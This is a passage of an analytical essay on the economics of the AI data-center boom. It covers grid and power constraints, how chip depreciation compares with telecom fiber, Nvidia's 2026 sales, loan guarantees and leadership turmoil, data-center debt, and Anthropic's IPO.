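A developer can build a data center in a year or two. Before the data center can draw a gigawatt from the grid, the utility has to work out whether its lines and power plants could handle the extra load at the busiest hour of the year. Often they cannot, so the utility has to add a substation, large transformers or a new transmission line. Manufacturers take a long time to deliver large transformers, and a new line may cross hundreds of people's land and need permits from several authorities. Applicants also wait in a queue, which some developers lengthen by applying in several places for a project they will build only once.

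The venture investor Khosla (2026) puts the wait for a new grid connection at seven years and suggests that data centers disconnect from the grid. He was OpenAI's first institutional investor, so he has an interest in getting data centers running quickly. But others describe the same problem. Stratechery noted that Amazon told investors it was constrained by power rather than chips. Power for the most ambitious sites is arriving much more slowly than the announcements did, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, expects that many of those announced "will never be built" or will open partly empty, TechCentral.ie reported.

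One way around the queue is to build data centers where there is already spare power. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, explained in McKinsey's *The AI infrastructure of the future* that a federal tax credit had encouraged companies to build wind and solar farms in West Texas. Some of these farms had no local market for their electricity and no transmission line to carry it elsewhere.

The other way is to generate power on site, usually by burning natural gas. This is often more expensive than buying from the grid. A grid pools hundreds of plants, so customers rarely notice when one breaks down, but a data center that relies on its own power has to buy spare generators. There are also waiting lists for gas turbines. But on the Abilene figures above, leaving the chips idle for two months costs more than paying twice the grid price for a year. A builder could therefore pay double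 for power and still save money overall if it opened two months earlier for each year of the chips' lives.

Two idle months cost about $634 million, more than the roughly $526 million that paying double for electricity adds in a year. A builder that avoids a full year of waiting gains $3.8 billion, which more than covers the extra cost of electricity over the chips' five-year life.

### Fiber and chips compared

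The comparison with telecom has a weakness that a simple example brings out. The figures are illustrative. One company spends $10 billion on fiber that lasts 20 years. Another spends $10 billion on a data center, with $6 billion going on chips and $4 billion on buildings and power equipment. With depreciation, the yearly costs are:

| What the $10 billion buys | Assumed life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
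| Fiber | 20 years | $0.5 billion |
| Data center | Chips 5 years, the rest 20 | $1.2 billion + $0.2 billion = $1.4 billion |
| Data center, longer-lived chips | Chips 6 years, the rest 15 | $1.0 billion + $0.27 billion = $1.27 billion |
| Data center, shorter-lived chips | Chips 3 years, the rest 20 | $2.0 billion + $0.2 billion = $2.2 billion |

Under the main assumptions, the data center has to earn nearly three times as much as the fiber each year just to cover depreciation. To stay in business for 20 years, the data center's owner has to buy chips four times. If prices stay the same, that costs $24 billion, or $28 billion with the buildings and power equipment. The fiber company also has to buy lasers and receivers, which the example leaves out, but it can put off buying them until it has customers.

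The six-year and 15-year lives come from a forecast that DSHR's Blog (2026) considers very generous to the hyperscalers. It doubts that chips more than two generations old can earn enough to pay for their power, cooling and space. It also doubts that the data centers now being built can hold Nvidia's next major generation of racks. If this is right, some of the buildings will become obsolete nearly as fast as the chips.

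Scarce power makes this worse. In the forum discussion *OpenAI is walking away from expanding its Stargate data center with Oracle*, which followed a CNBC report in March 2026, the owner of a small AI company argued that Oracle's data centers would be outdated by the time they opened. He expected Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to be five times as efficient by then as the Blackwell chips inside. If that figure is right, a site with a fixed supply of electricity would get only a fifth as much computing from the Blackwell chips as from Vera Rubin chips.

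Malik did not say so, but his claim that chip costs fall by a factor of three each year similarly implies that a rival that waited two years could buy the example's $6 billion of computing for about $670 million. Building first pays only if the early customers are worth more than the difference, or if the rival cannot get chips and power at any price.

The short life of AI equipment would at least make a glut end sooner than the one that followed the telecom bust, when unused fiber stayed in the ground and held down prices for years. If AI companies built too much and then stopped buying, most of the surplus would be obsolete within about five years, though its owners would lose more of their money.

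### Objections to the comparison

Today's largest data-center builders are far richer than the telecom carriers were, a contrast IEEE ComSoc also draws. In *What AI's spending boom is really buying* (2025), Axios counted nearly $400 billion of cash at Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta. Even with Apple's share, that would cover less than eight months of the $630 billion the other four planned to spend in 2026. The rest has to come from current profits and borrowing. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach (2026) estimates that the four were raising capital spending by about 70 percent in a year. He also points to their rising debt and shrinking free cash flow, the cash a company has left after capital spending.

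Still, the hyperscalers could write off a generation of chips and carry on, which Global Crossing could not have done with its cables. Their wealth makes a telecom-style wave of bankruptcies among them less likely and strengthens the argument that they will outlast their rivals. It does not protect OpenAI, whose commitments far exceed its revenue.

The second objection concerns demand. Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, notes that only 2.7 percent of the new fiber was in use by 2002, and concludes that the fundamentals of the AI boom look completely different. In 2026 Stratechery described a worsening shortage of computing that forced companies to choose between uses for it. This is the best reason to doubt the comparison. But demand depends on price, and AI labs pay for much of their computing with investors' money. If that funding stopped, the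 shortage would ease somewhat. Malik's evidence of paying users matters because their spending would continue.

Alderson's figures for the size of the telecom boom are less convincing. He puts the cost of laying 80 to 90 million miles of fiber at about $2 trillion, or over $4 trillion in 2025 dollars, which would make annual spending in that boom larger than what the hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. At that price, each mile of a single glass strand would have cost more than $20,000. IEEE ComSoc's estimate for fiber across the United States is just over $100 billion, so the $2 trillion presumably includes many other kinds of telecom investment.

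Others accept that AI is a bubble and welcome it. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* argues that manias fund useful things that cautious investors would not. The chips themselves are poor candidates for lasting value, but power plants and chip factories can run for decades. The wind farms of West Texas are an encouraging precedent, because companies built them where few people could use the electricity and Crusoe later found a use for it.

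The energy analyst Lovins (2025) is less hopeful. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he warns of a "12-figure overbuild", at least $100 billion of unneeded investment, because the technical efficiency of AI roughly quadruples each year and nobody knows how much electricity AI will need. He wants those who stand to gain from the new plants to carry the risk. Otherwise, a utility that builds for a data center that never opens may recover the cost from its other customers.

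On-site generators shift more of that risk to the builder, but they are less useful to anyone else if the data center fails. They are quick to install because they do not need a new transmission line, but without one they cannot supply a town.

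## How his arguments fared in the second half of 2026

Malik died before the events that tested his arguments in the second half of 2026. Nvidia's sales doubled, and its chief executive resigned and returned within two weeks. Electricity stayed scarce, and the companies building data centers borrowed far more than before. Anthropic, an AI lab that rents most of its computing, held the largest initial public offering on record.

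### Nvidia's sales

In March Malik had defended Huang's forecast of at least $1 trillion in demand through 2027, and by November the forecast looked cautious. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centers brought in about 93 percent of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, even with no sales of data-center chips to China. It also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which covers most of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

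For a rough comparison with Huang's figures, if Nvidia's revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 was no higher than the $57.0 billion of autumn 2025, its revenue for the year would be about $399 billion. Growth of 75 percent would bring in nearly $700 billion the year after, for a two-year total of $1.1 trillion. Nvidia's own forecast now reaches more than two thirds of even the trillion dollars a year that Malik had read into Huang's claim, though most of that money is still to come.

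The sales also show where Nvidia's position is weaker. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-center products in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from a mixed group of AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, whose purchases had nearly tripled in a year. The growth rates imply that sales to hyperscalers rose by about 70 percent and that the mixed group accounted for more than half of the total increase. Hyperscalers are the customers best able to design their own chips, so the slower growth in their purchases may be an early sign of competition, although they started from a much larger base. The mixed group includes neoclouds, some of which buy with Nvidia's help.

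Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The goods it sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments cover more than three years of purchases, so Nvidia needs the growth it is forecasting. It also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, to fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) links a new pricing strategy for fiscal 2028 to rising costs.

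### Nvidia's guarantees

In 2024 Malik said that Nvidia was doing what Lucent did, and the comparison fits much better after August 2026. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's maximum liability under its guarantees at $118 billion, including $105 billion covering the Ohio data center for OpenAI. The total is about 25 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at the October quarter's pace, compared with 24 percent for Lucent's promises to its customers in 2000.

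Lucent, however, mostly promised loans, and customers had already borrowed part of the money. Nvidia pays only if a partner defaults, and it had paid nothing by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Its exposure grows in stages as builders complete the projects. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, also said the OpenAI guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Nvidia's profit from two quarters would cover the full $118 billion. But Nvidia would probably take the loss while its own sales were falling, as with its OpenAI shares.

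In return for the guarantee, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment at the site, which kept AMD's chips and OpenAI's own out of a very large data center. Nvidia was now using its credit to take orders away from competitors, as Lucent had.

The guarantees are only part of Nvidia's support for its customers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* called the company "something of a central bank" for buyers outside the tech giants. According to Parekh's (2026) breakdown of the total in *AI*, as of July Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, including promises to buy computing capacity, and had put or promised more than $7 billion of equity directly into AI cloud companies. The equity helps pay for the part of a GPU purchase that lenders will not fund, and the guarantees and capacity promises make lenders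 more willing to fund the rest.

Six months after Malik wrote about Huang's private criticism of OpenAI, Nvidia took on its largest known guarantee for the company. Nvidia's dependence on OpenAI's orders, which Malik had also pointed out, explains the deal better than Huang's criticism does.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned from Nvidia over a personal relationship that raised national security concerns. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026), and Nvidia announced it the next day. Kress became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and director, according to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government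 input* (2026). Nvidia said senior government officials had given the board confidence that his return posed no security risk.

Jones remained chair and Kress remained chief financial officer. The board's investigation continued, independent directors took over supervising export controls, and Nvidia began looking for a compliance chief who would report to a board committee, according to GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026).

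Nvidia's shares rose about 26 percent on the news of Huang's return, and the Nasdaq index rose more than 5 percent. Investors reacted more strongly to his return than they had to DeepSeek in January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent over a possible drop in demand for GPUs. Yet Nvidia had published record results and raised its forecast while Huang was away. Customers order years ahead and he was gone for only eleven days, so this is weak evidence of how Nvidia would do without him in the long run. Kress may have mattered more than Huang on lending, since she reportedly cut the OpenAI guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion, according to Technopolis News.

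### Electricity

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centers would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment limit this growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and the agency does not expect developers to build all of them.

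Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), so the projection allows for an average increase of about 103 terawatt-hours a year. At the October quarter's pace, Nvidia's data-center sales come to $430 billion a year. If a gigawatt of capacity contains about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment, a year's sales would equip about 12 gigawatts, which would use about 108 terawatt-hours a year at full power.

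So at current sales, Nvidia's chips could use up the whole projected increase, even without the 75 percent growth the company expects. The gap may be smaller than it looks because data centers rarely draw their full power, some new chips replace old ones, and newer systems may cost more per gigawatt. The agency's projection may also be too low. If none of this closes the gap, some buyers won't have enough power to run all their chips.

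Electricity clearly affected where and how soon companies could build, but their chip orders still doubled in dollar value from the year before. The agency's list of shortages also supports Malik's essay on memory, because a builder with plenty of power can still run short of memory or packaging.

Some companies respond to local power shortages by linking data centers in different regions. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected a site in Atlanta with one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, so that both could work on the same training job. Light takes nearly 6 milliseconds to travel that far through fiber, so engineers have to have the sites exchange data less often than the chips within each site do. A company can then use 500 megawatts in each of two places when neither grid can supply a gigawatt, which makes the long-haul fiber that carriers overbuilt in the 1990s a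 partial substitute for local power.

### Returns on the spending

Nvidia's profits are part of what its customers spent, so they do not show that the spending paid off. The four largest hyperscalers had planned more than $630 billion of capital spending for 2026. Assuming the same mix of chips and buildings as in the earlier $10 billion example, depreciation on one year's spending would be about $88 billion a year. If the companies kept spending at the same rate, annual depreciation would reach about $440 billion by the fifth year. The companies would have to earn or save at least that much a year with the new equipment before making any profit on it.

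On 9 November, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent with the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. These effects are small for what is set to be one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, because most of the money goes on imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, the purchase adds to investment and the import subtracts the same amount.

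Furman also called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This is the more serious problem for Malik's argument that users would come to pay for the boom. Businesses will keep paying for AI if it saves them money or brings in sales, and over time those benefits should show up as higher productivity. The benefits may be delayed, since companies often need years to reorganize around a new technology and many of the data centers have not opened yet, but the builders have to repay their debts on a fixed schedule.

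Those debts grew quickly in 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes what the Federal Reserve's November Financial Stability Report found about data-center financing. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the total for 2023. Such debt made up about 31 percent of new investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent.

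Seven companies, including Nvidia and the four largest hyperscalers, had also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. More than $1 trillion of this was for leases that had not started. The rest was mostly take-or-pay contracts, in which a customer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered, and residual value guarantees, in which a company promises to make up the difference if an asset loses more value than expected. The Fed warned that these sums are undiscounted and not directly comparable with debt. Still, a hyperscaler with a take-or-pay contract for computing nobody wants would be in much the same position as a telecom carrier that owed interest on dark fiber.

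The Fed also compared the AI boom with the telecom boom. 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告* that the Fed wrote that investment might soon outpace the telecom cycle of the 1990s, but that strong cash flow had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until this year. Their advantage over the telecom carriers shrinks as they borrow more.

### Owners and renters

The rates of progress that Malik cited in February 2025 implied that a given AI result would get about 12 times cheaper each year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The close match may be partly luck, but Malik had the scale of the change right. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost fell even faster: a score of 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30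 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold drop.

If costs fall 13-fold a year, a company that waits a year can match today's results for a thirteenth of the price, which is bad for anyone who built a data center to sell those results. Total spending can still double if use grows 26-fold, or if use grows less but users move to better models, which cost more. Nvidia's doubled sales suggest that its customers are betting on growth of about this size.

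Cheap open-weight models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, add to the pressure on labs. Anyone can download one and run it on rented chips, so its developer can reach users without owning the computers to serve them. The best open-weight models trail the leading American models by some months, which matters for difficult work but much less for routine tasks. Open-weight models are less of a threat to Nvidia, because somebody still has to run them on a chip. Nvidia has even agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models.

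Neoclouds need affordable financing as well as scarce equipment. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN own many GPUs during a shortage, but their shares fell 15 to 20 percent in a single week of October 2026, according to Parekh. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 percent. At that rate, a company that borrowed $10 billion to build a data center would owe $1.5 billion a year in interest, slightly more than the $1.4 billion in yearly depreciation in the earlier example. A hyperscaler that borrowed more cheaply could charge less for the same computing and still make a profit.

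Anthropic's success is the strongest evidence against the idea that a winner must own its infrastructure. It went public on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it, and Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion.

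That spring Malik had warned against buying Anthropic stock at a $1 trillion valuation before the company filed its accounts. Anyone who bought anyway would have roughly doubled their money on paper. His remark about being deep in a bubble had come too early to help investors, much as his mockery of Doerr had in the 1990s.

Anthropic gets most of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In October 2025 it arranged to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. A month later it committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. These deals secured scarce capacity years ahead without Anthropic paying to build most of it, though it has to keep earning enough to pay for its use. It also announced a $50 billion plan for custom data centers with the cloud company Fluidstack, which suggests it wanted more control than its existing providers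 offered.

Those landlords, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, did well too. Anthropic pays all three for computing, and each has invested in the company or agreed to. They also compete with it for customers and need many of the same chips for their own models. If the shortage gets worse, Anthropic will depend on its contracts to keep them supplying a rival.
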